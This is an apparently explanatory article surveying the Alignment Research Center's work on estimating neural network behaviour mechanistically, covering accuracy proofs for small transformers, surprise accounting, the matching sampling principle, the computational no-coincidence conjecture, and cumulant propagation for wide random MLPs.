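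A heuristic estimator can instead presume that the errors are unrelated. Gabriel Wu drafted such an estimate for the largest-number networks, roughly following the cubic proof but approximating the errors instead of bounding them. According to ARC, the estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds are. This is weak evidence for the approach, because a lower bound has to allow for errors that do not occur and because the comparison leaves out sampling. The estimate also lacks a proof's main advantage. If someone had hidden a failure in weights that look like noise, the proof's bound would still hold, but an estimator that presumed the noise would cancel could miss the failure.

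### Modular addition and permutations

The largest-number networks have no ReLU neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to transformers with a layer of 512 of them. These networks add two numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and output the remainder after division by 59. They represent numbers as angles, at a handful of frequencies k. For a candidate answer c, the neurons with frequency k together approximate an integral whose value is known:

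∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. The result is largest when c is the right answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve, at its own value of φ.

After separating out a part that is easy to handle exactly, the researchers show that the curve's slope never exceeds 2. They can then bound each rectangle's error using only its width and position. The sum of these bounds limits the total error for every input at once, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of neurons. In the main network, this guaranteed a relative error of at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The true error was 3% to 5%, so the bounds were 11 to 16 times the true error.

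The bound is again loose because it ignores cancellation between errors. Where the rectangles cover one stretch of the curve too densely and the next too thinly, the errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues found no computationally efficient way to account for this. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every neuron used matching frequencies for its input and output, as the explanation requires. The method gave informative bounds for most of these 100 networks, but it bounds the error of one layer, not the accuracy of the whole network.

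Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound on accuracy in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their networks combine two permutations of five objects into one, and since there are 120 such permutations, there are 14,400 inputs. Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised network close to the real one. In the idealised network, the score of a candidate answer depends only on how it differs from the correct one, so the correct answer outscores the runner-up by the same margin on every input. The program then bounds the difference between the two networks' scores, and certifies that the real network is correct on the inputs where this difference is too small to overturn the margin.

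Wu and colleagues' explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and computing the bound was three times faster than brute force. A false explanation cannot raise the bound above the true accuracy, because the program that computes the bound has to return a valid one for any explanation. Wu and colleagues could not obtain a useful bound from either of two earlier explanations of the same kind of network, and they argue that both are incomplete.

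### Bounding the share of inputs with a property

Other tools produce guarantees automatically, without a human explanation. Ordinary verification checks whether a property holds for every input in some region, while quantitative verification bounds the share of inputs that have it. An exact count is intractable in general, because ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. If x and y are bits, ReLU(x + y − 1) equals 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − x flips a bit. Combining these operations gives a network that outputs 1 on exactly the inputs that satisfy a given formula. Counting such inputs is therefore #P-hard, like the problem of combining partial sums described earlier.

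*BaB-prob* (2025) uses branch and bound to calculate guaranteed limits on the probability that a network's output is positive. It finds two linear functions of the input, one that never exceeds the output and one that never falls below it. The probabilities that these functions are positive give a lower and an upper limit. If the limits are too far apart, the algorithm picks a neuron and considers the inputs that switch it on separately from those that switch it off. The limits for each case are usually tighter, and adding the two lower limits and the two upper limits gives valid limits for the whole network. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes similar splitting in ordinary verification, where the splitting continues until every case is proved or refuted by a counterexample.

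The number of cases can double with every split. The contest network described earlier has 2,048 neurons, which would allow up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ cases, so the method is practical only when a small fraction of them is enough. Rare failures make this harder, because to guarantee a failure probability below one in a million, the algorithm has to keep splitting until the unresolved cases have a total probability below that.

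### Surprise accounting

A proof's length and the tightness of its bound have different units, which makes it hard to say whether one explanation is better than another. ARC proposes a single score in bits, which it calls surprise accounting. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The score of an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

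The first term counts the facts in the explanation that could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once those facts are known. A lower total means a better explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections. Its upper and lower halves each have seven gates and take the same eight input bits, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs 1 on all 256 possible inputs.

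| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Probability of a 1 on each input | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

The final gate could have been AND or OR, so specifying that it is OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs 1 for three of its four input combinations. This leaves a surprise of log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits, for each of the 256 inputs.

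At the eight circuit inputs, one half has a NOT gate exactly where the other lacks one, while at the seven later connections the NOT gates in the two halves match. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the halves' signals exact opposites at the start, with a correlation of −1. If the AND and OR gates were unrelated, this correlation would halve at each of three layers, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. The probability of a 1 would then be 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

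Finally, every AND gate in the upper half corresponds to an OR gate in the lower half, and vice versa, which adds another 7 bits. NOT (A AND B) equals (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so the lower half always outputs the opposite of the upper half. One of the two is always 1, so the final OR gate always outputs 1.

An explanation is complete when its total surprise matches the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. ARC chose the upper half at random and built the lower half as its exact negation. The 23 facts in the explanation are the ones ARC fixed on purpose, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. A complete explanation can still leave some surprise. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation as long as no other has a lower total surprise. For a cryptographic hash function, the best option may be to treat the output as random.

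For trained networks, ARC hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, adjusting the explanation's free parameters to minimise the total surprise. It expects to do this while the network trains, to account for the optimisation that training applies. (A later section gives ARC's bit count for a small trained recurrent network.) Such a search could stall. In the circuit, the pattern of NOT gates uses 15 bits and lowers the total by only 0.08, so a search that kept only clear improvements might discard it, although the 23-bit explanation depends on it.

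## The conjecture that structure can match sampling

Surprise accounting ranks explanations, but a good score does not guarantee an accurate estimate of a network's behaviour. In 2025, ARC adopted a more practical standard: whether an explanation lets an estimator match the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that such an explanation always exists.

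### The first version

The principle applies to a family of functions M, such as all networks with a given arrangement of layers. Each choice of weights θ gives one function, M_θ, which takes an n-bit input x and returns a number. The aim is to estimate its average output, E[M_θ(x)], over uniformly random inputs.

ARC's first version says that every family has an estimator G, and every θ an explanation π, such that G meets three conditions for any tolerance ε above zero:

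1. It runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is at most a constant multiple of the time that 1/ε² runs of the network take.
2. Its error satisfies (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
3. It is mechanistic, which means roughly that it deduces the average from the structure of M_θ.

With ε = 0.01, the first two conditions allow G as much time as about 10,000 runs of the network and require it to be as accurate as a 10,000-run sample. The explanation's length can be at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. ARC wants to learn explanations alongside weights, so processing an explanation should take no longer than processing the weights. ARC also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence if describing an object's structure took much more space than the object itself.

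The second condition is weak when failures are rare. As the first section explained, if failures have probability p, always answering zero gives a lower mean squared error than sampling with fewer than 1/p runs. With a budget of 10,000 runs, G could therefore ignore any failure rarer than one in 10,000 and still meet the condition. ARC's plans for rare catastrophes therefore depend on a further hope, that an estimator that matches sampling on every network, including those with no structure to exploit, will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

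### An explanation that contains the answer

ARC points out a loophole in the first version. The explanation could contain the average output, worked out beforehand with unlimited computation, and G would only have to copy it.

ARC's repair gives the network a second input c, called the context, and asks for the average over x once c is known. For a chatbot, c might be the user's opening message and x everything random that follows. The explanation has to be ready before anyone draws c. A context of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, so a table of all the answers would be far longer than the weights. The error condition becomes

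E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

where the subscripts show which input each average covers.

ARC only requires G to be accurate on average over contexts c, because M might treat c as a computer program and run it on x. An estimator that was accurate for every c would then have to analyse any program, however hard to understand, without an explanation of it.

Random programs are still a hard case. As ε shrinks, G must approach the right answer for every program, though it may do so very slowly for some. ARC calls this claim "arguably bold" and thinks that such a G would probably have to search for structure itself. If the program is in θ instead, G receives an explanation. Solving that case would establish the principle for every other architecture, because a program can simulate any network.

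### Building the explanation during training

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version of the conjecture. In this version, a training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights, with the seed fixing the starting weights and the order of the training data. For every T, there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The error condition now averages over seeds as well as contexts.

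E would follow the training run and record structure as it forms. If E took as long as T, developing a model would take twice as much computation, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe. ARC also proposes watching training to handle networks whose workings are hard to discover from their finished weights, a problem discussed in a later section.

Neither version requires G to check that the explanation is true. Suppose every θ gives an unrelated random function, and someone searches them all for the one whose average output is furthest from 1/2. That function's structure doesn't reveal the search, so π can only include an unproven claim that it happened. If θ has k bits, there are 2^k candidates, and the most extreme average lies about 1.2√k standard deviations from 1/2, which makes its squared deviation about 1.4k times the usual one. ARC therefore calculates that an estimator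 that accepted no such claims without proof would take longer by a factor of the length of θ, which is impractical for a large network.

ARC prefers to have G use the explanation without verifying it. This is reasonable for a developer who runs E on its own training run, but an outside auditor who received the explanation from the developer would have less reason to trust it.

### What "mechanistic" means

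Without the third condition, ordinary sampling would satisfy the principle on average, so what the conjecture claims depends on the meaning of "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of the word and relies mostly on examples. In one, which resembles Wu's earlier circuit example but has a default estimate of 0, G runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator corrects only the 100 terms it has checked, so it gives 100/2ⁿ for n-bit inputs, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ when n is 100.

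If the network does always output 1, sampling is exactly right and the mechanistic answer is almost as wrong as possible. ARC accepts this, and believes that such a network must have a short explanation and that G should answer 1 only after receiving it. Wu draws much the same distinction between deductive and inductive reasoning. He concedes that inductive arguments are often more convincing, especially when they come with provable guarantees, but thinks deductive arguments better capture why a statement is true.

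ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the organisation's work, gives a working rule that an estimator should never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator cannot treat them as correlated in general, even if the samples come from a model of the activations that it derived from the weights.

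The same account illustrates the rule with prime factors. Let λ(i) be +1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average of λ up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Among the numbers from 1 to 20, eight have the value +1 and twelve have −1, so their sum is −4. Treating them as typical gives an average of −4/20, or −0.2. The mechanistic estimate is based on the presumption that λ averages zero and that its values are unrelated, so each unchecked number contributes zero and the estimate is −4/2³⁰, about −4 × 10⁻⁹.

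If those presumptions are right, the true average is typically about 1/√(2³⁰), or 0.00003, from zero, so the default answer of zero is about as accurate as a sample of a billion numbers. Mathematicians have proved that the average tends to zero, but not that the values are unrelated. ARC says that this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which is itself unproved. If the presumption turned out to be false, ARC would expect to find an argument that corrects the estimate.

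A mechanistic estimator may choose at random which numbers to check, because the rule restricts only what the estimator concludes about the numbers it hasn't checked. Avoiding randomness is not enough to make a method mechanistic, since averaging over the first 20 numbers still treats them as typical of the rest.

The principle is hard to test. It claims that a suitable estimator exists for every architecture, so failing to find one does not refute it. Because "mechanistic" has not been defined, people could also dispute whether a successful estimator qualifies. ARC says that its researchers' opinions on what qualifies are firm enough to guide their work. Individual cases are easier to test, because researchers can measure whether an algorithm that plainly avoids sampling achieves a lower error than sampling in the same time.

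### Why a gap should have a reason

ARC's argument for the principle starts from the example in the first section, a circuit with 100-bit inputs that outputs 1 on 49% of them, although a naive calculation predicts 50%. If the 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent coin flips, their average would typically differ from 1/2 by only 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a gap of one percentage point must have a cause.

One possible cause is that several gates share the same inputs, as in the earlier circuit. Given an explanation that includes this fact, G can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

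Alternatively, only ten of the input bits may affect the output. The circuit then has 1,024 distinct cases, and 49% is unremarkable because the average of that many coin flips typically differs from 50% by 1.6 percentage points. The explanation lists the ten bits, and G runs the circuit on all 1,024 cases.

If G has time for only 512 runs, it checks half the cases and uses 1/2 as the average for the others. Its mean squared error is 512 × ¼ / 1,024², or about 0.00012, a quarter of the 0.00049 for 512 random samples. Because examples like this leave little room to improve on sampling, ARC claims only that its estimators can match sampling in general.

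A less artificial example from Wu is estimating how many completed Sudoku grids exist. Each row, each column and each of the nine 3-by-3 boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9. Wu's first estimate treats all 27 requirements as independent. His second starts from grids with correct boxes and treats the 18 row and column requirements as independent. Both estimates are far too low, but we can explain why.

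Three boxes side by side contain each digit three times, so if two of the rows crossing them are correct, the third must be too. The same is true of columns, and allowing for both makes the estimate about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as large. The first two rows are also related. An exact count shows that about one in 50,000 sets of three correct boxes has all three rows correct, and using that figure removes nearly all the remaining error.

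| What the estimate allows for | Number of grids |
|---|---|
| Nothing (27 independent requirements) | 0.00003 |
| Correct boxes | 15,000 |
| The third row or column follows from the other two | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| How often three rows, or three columns, are correct together | 6.66 × 10²¹ |
| True number | 6.67 × 10²¹ |

Sudoku supports ARC's intuition, but people designed its rules and can state them in a sentence. The principle also requires the reason for a gap to be short and usable within sampling's time limit, and the argument about the circuit does not establish that it is. ARC says that if G does worse than sampling when given π, π must have left out part of the structure. On that reading, no failure could count against the principle. *A Mike's-Eye View* admits that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an explanation has to supply the structure, and says that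 continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag".

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The belief that every gap has a reason comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that there is always a reason for an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics. To distinguish this from ordinary induction, Hilton imagines that 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s. Induction would lead us to expect the excess to continue, but Gowers's principle implies only that it has a reason.

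ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states part of this idea as a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. The circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all possible inputs, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should do so, and the probability that none does is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have no such inputs for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones.

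The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checking program V that takes a circuit and a string π and meets two conditions. For every circuit with property P, V accepts some π of polynomial length. For 99% of random circuits, V rejects every π.

V may therefore accept some circuits that lack the property. The conjecture has to allow this because some circuits leave the first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ different inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, so such a circuit has property P by chance about 37% of the time. V has to accept those that have P, and it may be unable to distinguish them from the others. If the 99% in the conjecture were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

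The conjecture is unproven, and ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. A follow-up post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, shows that with one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. ARC says a disproof might lead it to change research direction and abandon its belief that networks are explainable in ARC's sense. A proof would support the idea that surprising behaviour has a short, checkable reason, but it would not establish the matching sampling principle, because V only accepts or rejects and may take far longer than sampling.

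*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version of the conjecture for neural networks. The coincidence is that no input in some large set makes all the outputs negative. This is surprising only if a random network's outputs on different inputs are almost independent, so the paper derives when that happens. For very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights, the condition is that the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard Gaussian.

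ReLU fails this condition because its average is 0.399. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the corresponding values in a wide random ReLU network have a correlation of 0.61 after one layer and 0.68 after two, and it approaches 1 with depth. If 0.399 is subtracted from the output of every ReLU, the correlation instead falls to 0.43 and then 0.36, and approaches zero. The result relies on an approximation for wide networks, which generally requires the width to grow exponentially with depth. It provides a precise setting for the conjecture but does not show whether the conjecture is true.

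### Cleverer sampling

The principle compares G with plain sampling. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting can be far more efficient than plain sampling, so an estimator that matches plain sampling could still be less efficient than these methods.

ARC replies that a cleverer sampler can itself be treated as a network. If a sampler uses random bits r to estimate a network's average output, and its estimates are right on average, then the function M′ that maps r to the sampler's estimate has the same average as the network. If the principle holds with ε = 1, a mechanistic estimator can estimate this average in about the time of one run of M′, with a squared error no larger than the variance of M′, which matches the cleverer sampler. Informally, this is because such a sampler exploits some structure in the network that a mechanistic estimator could exploit too.

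ARC says the argument is not quite conclusive, because it needs one estimator that works across many architectures, while the principle allows a different estimator for each. The reply also assumes the principle is true, so it cannot persuade someone who doubts it. When Wu and Hilton scored corrected estimates in their experiments, importance sampling did better than the methods based on activations.

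### Half-spaces and Hermite expansions

The first case ARC solved is geometric. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Its normal is the vector v that points into it at right angles to the boundary, and a point x lies in the half-space if v·x ≥ 0. Given k random normals in n dimensions, the problem is to estimate the share of directions that lie in all k half-spaces. This is also the probability that every neuron in a one-layer ReLU network is active. The problem has no trained weights, so G receives no explanation, and the normals serve as the context.

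Only the direction of x matters, so we can take x to be a vector of independent standard Gaussians. If the normals v₁ and v₂ have length 1, then z₁ = v₁·x and z₂ = v₂·x are also standard Gaussians, and their correlation ρ is the cosine of the angle between the normals. For two half-spaces, we need the probability that z₁ and z₂ are both positive.

A Hermite expansion answers this by writing a function of a Gaussian variable z as a sum of the polynomials 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. These suit Gaussian inputs because the average product of any two different ones is zero. The average square of the polynomial of degree j is j! (j × (j − 1) × ... × 1). To find its coefficient in the expansion, one averages the function times the polynomial and divides by j!. For the step function h(z), which is 1 when z is at least zero and 0 otherwise, this gives

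h(z) = 1/2 + 0.399z − 0.066(z³ − 3z) + ...

As Dunbar and Aaronson use in their proof, if z₁ and z₂ have correlation ρ, the average product of their degree-j polynomials is j!ρʲ, and polynomials of different degrees still average to zero. The probability that both variables are positive is therefore

E[h(z₁)h(z₂)] = 1/4 + ρ/(2π) + ρ³/(12π) + ...

Geometry gives the exact answer for ρ = 0.5. The normals are 60 degrees apart, so the two half-planes overlap in a wedge of 120 degrees, a third of the circle.

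| Highest degree kept | Estimate | Error | Sampled runs with the same mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.083 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.3296 | −0.0038 | about 16,000 |
| 3 | 0.3329 | −0.0004 | about 1.1 million |

The degree-0 estimate is 1/2 × 1/2, the value under the presumption of independence. The next term corrects it for the angle between the normals. The expansion also explains Dunbar and Aaronson's condition. An activation function with a nonzero average has a constant term, which gives every pair of inputs some correlation at the next layer.

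### Adding one half-space at a time

With many half-spaces, multiplying out all the expansions would produce an unmanageable number of terms. ARC's algorithm instead adds one half-space at a time and simplifies after each step, like the deduction-projection estimators described earlier. It starts with the constant polynomial 1. For each half-space, it multiplies the current polynomial by that half-space's step function and replaces the product with the closest polynomial of degree d or less. The estimate is the average of the final polynomial.

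Suppose d = 1 and three normals have pairwise correlations of 0.5. After one half-space the polynomial is 0.5 + 0.399z₁. After two it is 0.3296 + 0.1995(z₁ + z₂), whose constant term is the estimate in the table. Adding the third gives an estimate of 0.2444. The exact answer is 1/4, while treating the half-spaces as independent gives 1/8.

ARC sets d to the largest whole number for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². With 256 dimensions and 65,536 runs, d is 2 and the polynomial has 33,153 coefficients. Two random normals in n dimensions have a correlation of around 1/√n, so a term of degree j is about n^(−j/2) and its square is about n^(−j). The first omitted degree therefore adds a squared error of roughly n^(−(d+1)), which is below ε² because n^(d+1) exceeds 1/ε².

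Making the algorithm fast enough was the harder part, because finding the closest polynomial by ordinary regression takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴. Working with Hermite polynomials instead of plain powers reduces the total time to O(k(log 1/ε)²/ε²), compared with O(kn/ε²) for sampling. ARC reports that the algorithm competes with sampling in theory and in practice.

That guarantee holds on average over random normals. If two normals point in opposite directions, the half-spaces share only their boundary and the true answer is 0. The expansion gives 0.091 at degree 1 and still 0.064 at degree 3. ARC does not have a general solution for normals with arbitrary covariance or for normals chosen by a learning algorithm.

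### Random formulas and permanents

Hilton, Robinson and colleagues at ARC later generalised the method in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. They consider the average over x of any function of the form F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × ... × F(c_k, x), where the cᵢ are random. For half-spaces, each factor is a step function.

After multiplying the first few factors, the algorithm should keep the details that could affect the average once the remaining factors are included. Those factors haven't been examined yet, but their distribution is known. The researchers use it to calculate which components of the partial product are likely to matter most, then keep as many as the budget allows and drop the rest. In practice, they have managed this calculation only for problems with a lot of symmetry.

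One such problem is to count the solutions of a random logical formula. Each clause joins three variables with OR, possibly after negating some of them, and a solution must make every clause true. A random assignment makes a clause false with probability 1/8, so if clauses were independent, it would satisfy two of them with probability 49/64, or 0.766. But if one clause contains x₁ and the other contains NOT x₁, they cannot both be false, and the true probability is 0.75. If both contain x₁ and share no other variable, it is 0.781. The algorithm has to track such overlaps across many clauses.

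Another problem is estimating the permanent of a random matrix, which is the sum of all products formed by taking one entry from each row and column. When each entry is +1 or −1 at random, any two of these products are uncorrelated, so an estimator can start from zero and correct only the products it checks, as in the prime-factor example. ARC originally listed this case among its successes, but Hilton and colleagues call it trivial. When the entries are 0 or 1, the products are correlated, and the researchers' method is still further behind sampling. For half-spaces and logical formulas, they report roughly matching or beating sampling up to logarithmic factors. They have published their working notes but say a full paper may not appear for some time.

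None of these problems needs an explanation, because all the parameters are random. ARC's later algorithm for wide random MLPs also works without one. These cases test whether a mechanistic estimator can compete with sampling, but not whether an explanation can capture what training adds. ARC studies them partly because every trained network starts from random weights. ARC also hopes, more speculatively, that an explanation could compress a trained network into a shorter description with no structure left to exploit. An estimator that worked on random descriptions might then work on the compressed one. ARC does not know whether an explaining algorithm could find such a description in the time that training takes.

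## Random networks estimated without running them

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the goal of estimating any trained network to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network has random weights before training, and following the network through each training step is the inductive step. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) address part of the base case in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method never runs the network on an input, and for wide networks with few layers it needs far less computation than sampling to reach the same error.

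### One network, many inputs

The networks have n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n ReLU neurons each. Every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n. ReLU halves the average square of the values passing through it, and the factor of 2 in the variance compensates for this, so the values stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs, given the weights of one particular network.

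Most theory of random networks averages over the weights rather than over the inputs to one fixed network. The mean output averaged this way is zero, because reversing the signs of the last weight matrix reverses every output. But in a particular wide network with one hidden layer, each output's average over inputs is typically about 0.8 above or below zero, depending on the weights. Physicists call an average for fixed weights "quenched" and an average over weights "annealed". *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2024) gives sharp estimates of the distribution of outputs over random weights, in powers of 1/n, where n sets the network's width. Such results describe how networks of a given width tend to behave, but they cannot distinguish one network from another.

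Wu and colleagues estimate each network's mean output from that network's weights. They average over weights only to score the method, by comparing each estimate with the true value and averaging the squared errors over many networks.

### Cumulants

The method describes each layer's values by their cumulants, which are summary statistics of a distribution. The first-order cumulant κ[X] is the mean of X, and the second-order cumulant κ[X, Y] is the covariance of X and Y, or the variance when X and Y are the same. In general, the average of a product is a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into groups, and each way contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. For one and two variables this gives

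E[X] = κ[X]

E[XY] = κ[X]κ[Y] + κ[X, Y].

There are five ways to divide three variables, so

E[XYZ] = κ[X]κ[Y]κ[Z] + κ[X]κ[Y, Z] + κ[Y]κ[X, Z] + κ[Z]κ[X, Y] + κ[X, Y, Z].

The last term is the part of the average that the means and covariances do not account for. It is zero for a Gaussian distribution, as are all higher-order cumulants, so cumulants of order three and above measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. For example, if Z is a standard Gaussian, ReLU(Z) has a mean of 0.399, a variance of 0.341 and a third cumulant of 0.326. Dividing the third cumulant by the variance to the power 3/2 gives a skewness of 1.64, which reflects the spike at zero and the long tail to the right.

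The wider the network, the less of this skewness reaches the next layer. Each neuron there receives a weighted sum of n activations. If the activations were independent, the third cumulant of the sum would be 0.326 times the sum of the cubed weights. The cubed weights have random signs and mostly cancel, so at width 256 the skewness of the sum is typically only about 0.025. This is an instance of the central limit theorem, by which sums of many small independent contributions are close to Gaussian.

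For polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove upper bounds on the typical size of the cumulants. The table gives these bounds, without constant factors, for the values just before the activation function.

| Cumulant | Typical size | At n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or variance | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of two neurons | 1/√n | 0.06 |
| Third order | 1/n | 0.004 |
| Fourth order, with neurons in pairs, such as κ[X, X, Y, Y] | 1/n | 0.004 |
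| Other fourth order | 1/n^1.5 | 0.0002 |

### Passing cumulants through the network

Cumulant propagation carries these statistics from the input to the output. ARC introduced the technique in an appendix to its 2022 paper on the presumption of independence. The user chooses the highest cumulant order, K, and K = 2 gives a form of the covariance propagation described earlier. The calculation starts from the input's cumulants, which are known exactly. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0.

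Multiplying by a weight matrix W changes the cumulants in a simple way. If Z = WX, then

κ[Z_i, Z_j, Z_k] = the sum over all a, b and c of W_ia W_jb W_kc κ[X_a, X_b, X_c],

and the other orders follow the same pattern. This step adds no error, but it is the expensive part. There are n³ third-order cumulants, and multiplying in the matrix one position at a time takes about n⁴ operations. For order K, the cost is about n^(K+1).

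The activation function is harder, because the cumulants of ReLU(Z) depend on the whole distribution of Z. The method writes ReLU as a Hermite expansion, using a separate Gaussian for each neuron that matches the neuron's own mean and variance. For two neurons that are jointly Gaussian, this gives the covariance as a series:

Cov[ReLU(Z_i), ReLU(Z_j)] = p_i p_j Cov[Z_i, Z_j] + (a multiple of Cov[Z_i, Z_j]²) + ...

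Here p_i is the probability that neuron i is active (Z_i > 0). In a wide random network, the covariance between two neurons is small and its square is much smaller, so the first term is enough.

With K = 2, the means and covariances pass through each weight matrix as described earlier. At the activation step, the method computes each neuron's new mean and variance exactly for its matching Gaussian, and uses p_i p_j Cov[Z_i, Z_j] as the new covariance of neurons i and j.

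After the last hidden layer, one more matrix multiplication turns the means into the estimate. When K is higher, the activation-step formula has one term for each way of linking the neurons through the tracked cumulants, and the method keeps the terms that are large enough to matter.

According to Wu and colleagues' error analysis, using Kuang and Lin's exact formula for the covariance instead of only the first term would make very little difference in wide random networks, because the terms it adds shrink faster with width than the remaining error. The exact formula can matter much more in narrow networks or when neurons are strongly correlated.

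### Why repeated neurons cause trouble

The method calculates variances separately, although a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself. Replacing the exact value for two standard Gaussians passing through ReLU with the first term of the series shows why.

| Correlation before ReLU | First term | Exact covariance after ReLU | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16, a typical size at width 256 | 0.0156 | 0.0159 | −2% |
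| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.145 | −14% |
| 1, a neuron with itself | 0.25 | 0.341 | −27% |

The error for two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, because their correlation shrinks too. A neuron's correlation with itself is 1 at any width, so its estimated variance stays 27% too low. In the next layer, if a neuron has mean zero and its estimated variance is 27% too low, its estimated mean after ReLU is about 14% too low. Tracking higher orders does not help, because the same problem affects every cumulant that contains a neuron more than once.

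Wu and colleagues solve this with what they call power cumulants. They treat the square of a neuron's activation as a separate quantity with its own Hermite expansion, and do the same for higher powers. No neuron then appears twice in the same cumulant, and ordinary cumulants follow from exact identities such as

κ[X, X] = κ[X²] − κ[X]²

κ[X, X, Y] = κ[X², Y] − 2κ[X]κ[X, Y].

The average of ReLU(Z)² for a Gaussian Z has an exact formula, so a single number can replace an infinite series of terms that do not shrink as the network gets wider.

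A second problem occurs only when K is odd. Fourth-order cumulants in which neurons appear in pairs are typically about 1/n in size, the same as third-order ones. An estimator with K = 3 that dropped them would have a squared error of around 1/n² instead of 1/n³. Tracking every fourth-order cumulant would take too much computation, so the method keeps only the sum of κ[X_i, X_i, X_j, X_j] over all pairs of neurons. This sum measures how much the overall size of a layer's activations varies from input to input, beyond the variation in a Gaussian with the same covariances. One number is enough because the next weight matrix is random, with all directions equally likely. With K = 1, the extra number is the sum of the variances, and the method treats the neurons as uncorrelated and having equal variance.

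With both repairs, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. Wu and colleagues tested networks with four hidden layers and found that the error fell at this rate once the networks were wide enough. When they removed the repairs, the error stopped falling with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling. ARC says it found these details only because its research aimed to outperform sampling.

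### Saving a factor of the width

At width 256, the third-order cumulants form a 256-by-256-by-256 array, or tensor, of 16.8 million numbers. Updating them takes most of the computation when K = 3. In a random network, however, the whole tensor follows from a much smaller set of numbers, because the input has no third-order cumulants and each layer creates new ones mainly by combining covariances. For neurons a, b and c, the bend in ReLU at neuron b produces a cumulant proportional to Cov[a, b] × Cov[b, c].

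The factorized version of the method stores three matrices A, B and C instead of the tensor, with

κ[X_a, X_b, X_c] = the sum over j of A_aj B_bj C_cj,

averaged over the six orderings of a, b and c. To pass through a weight matrix W, it replaces A, B and C with WA, WB and WC. These are ordinary matrix products and take about n³ operations, compared with n⁴ for the full tensor. The final estimate is exactly the same. For any K of at least 3, a similar representation reduces the cost from about n^(K+1) to n^K.

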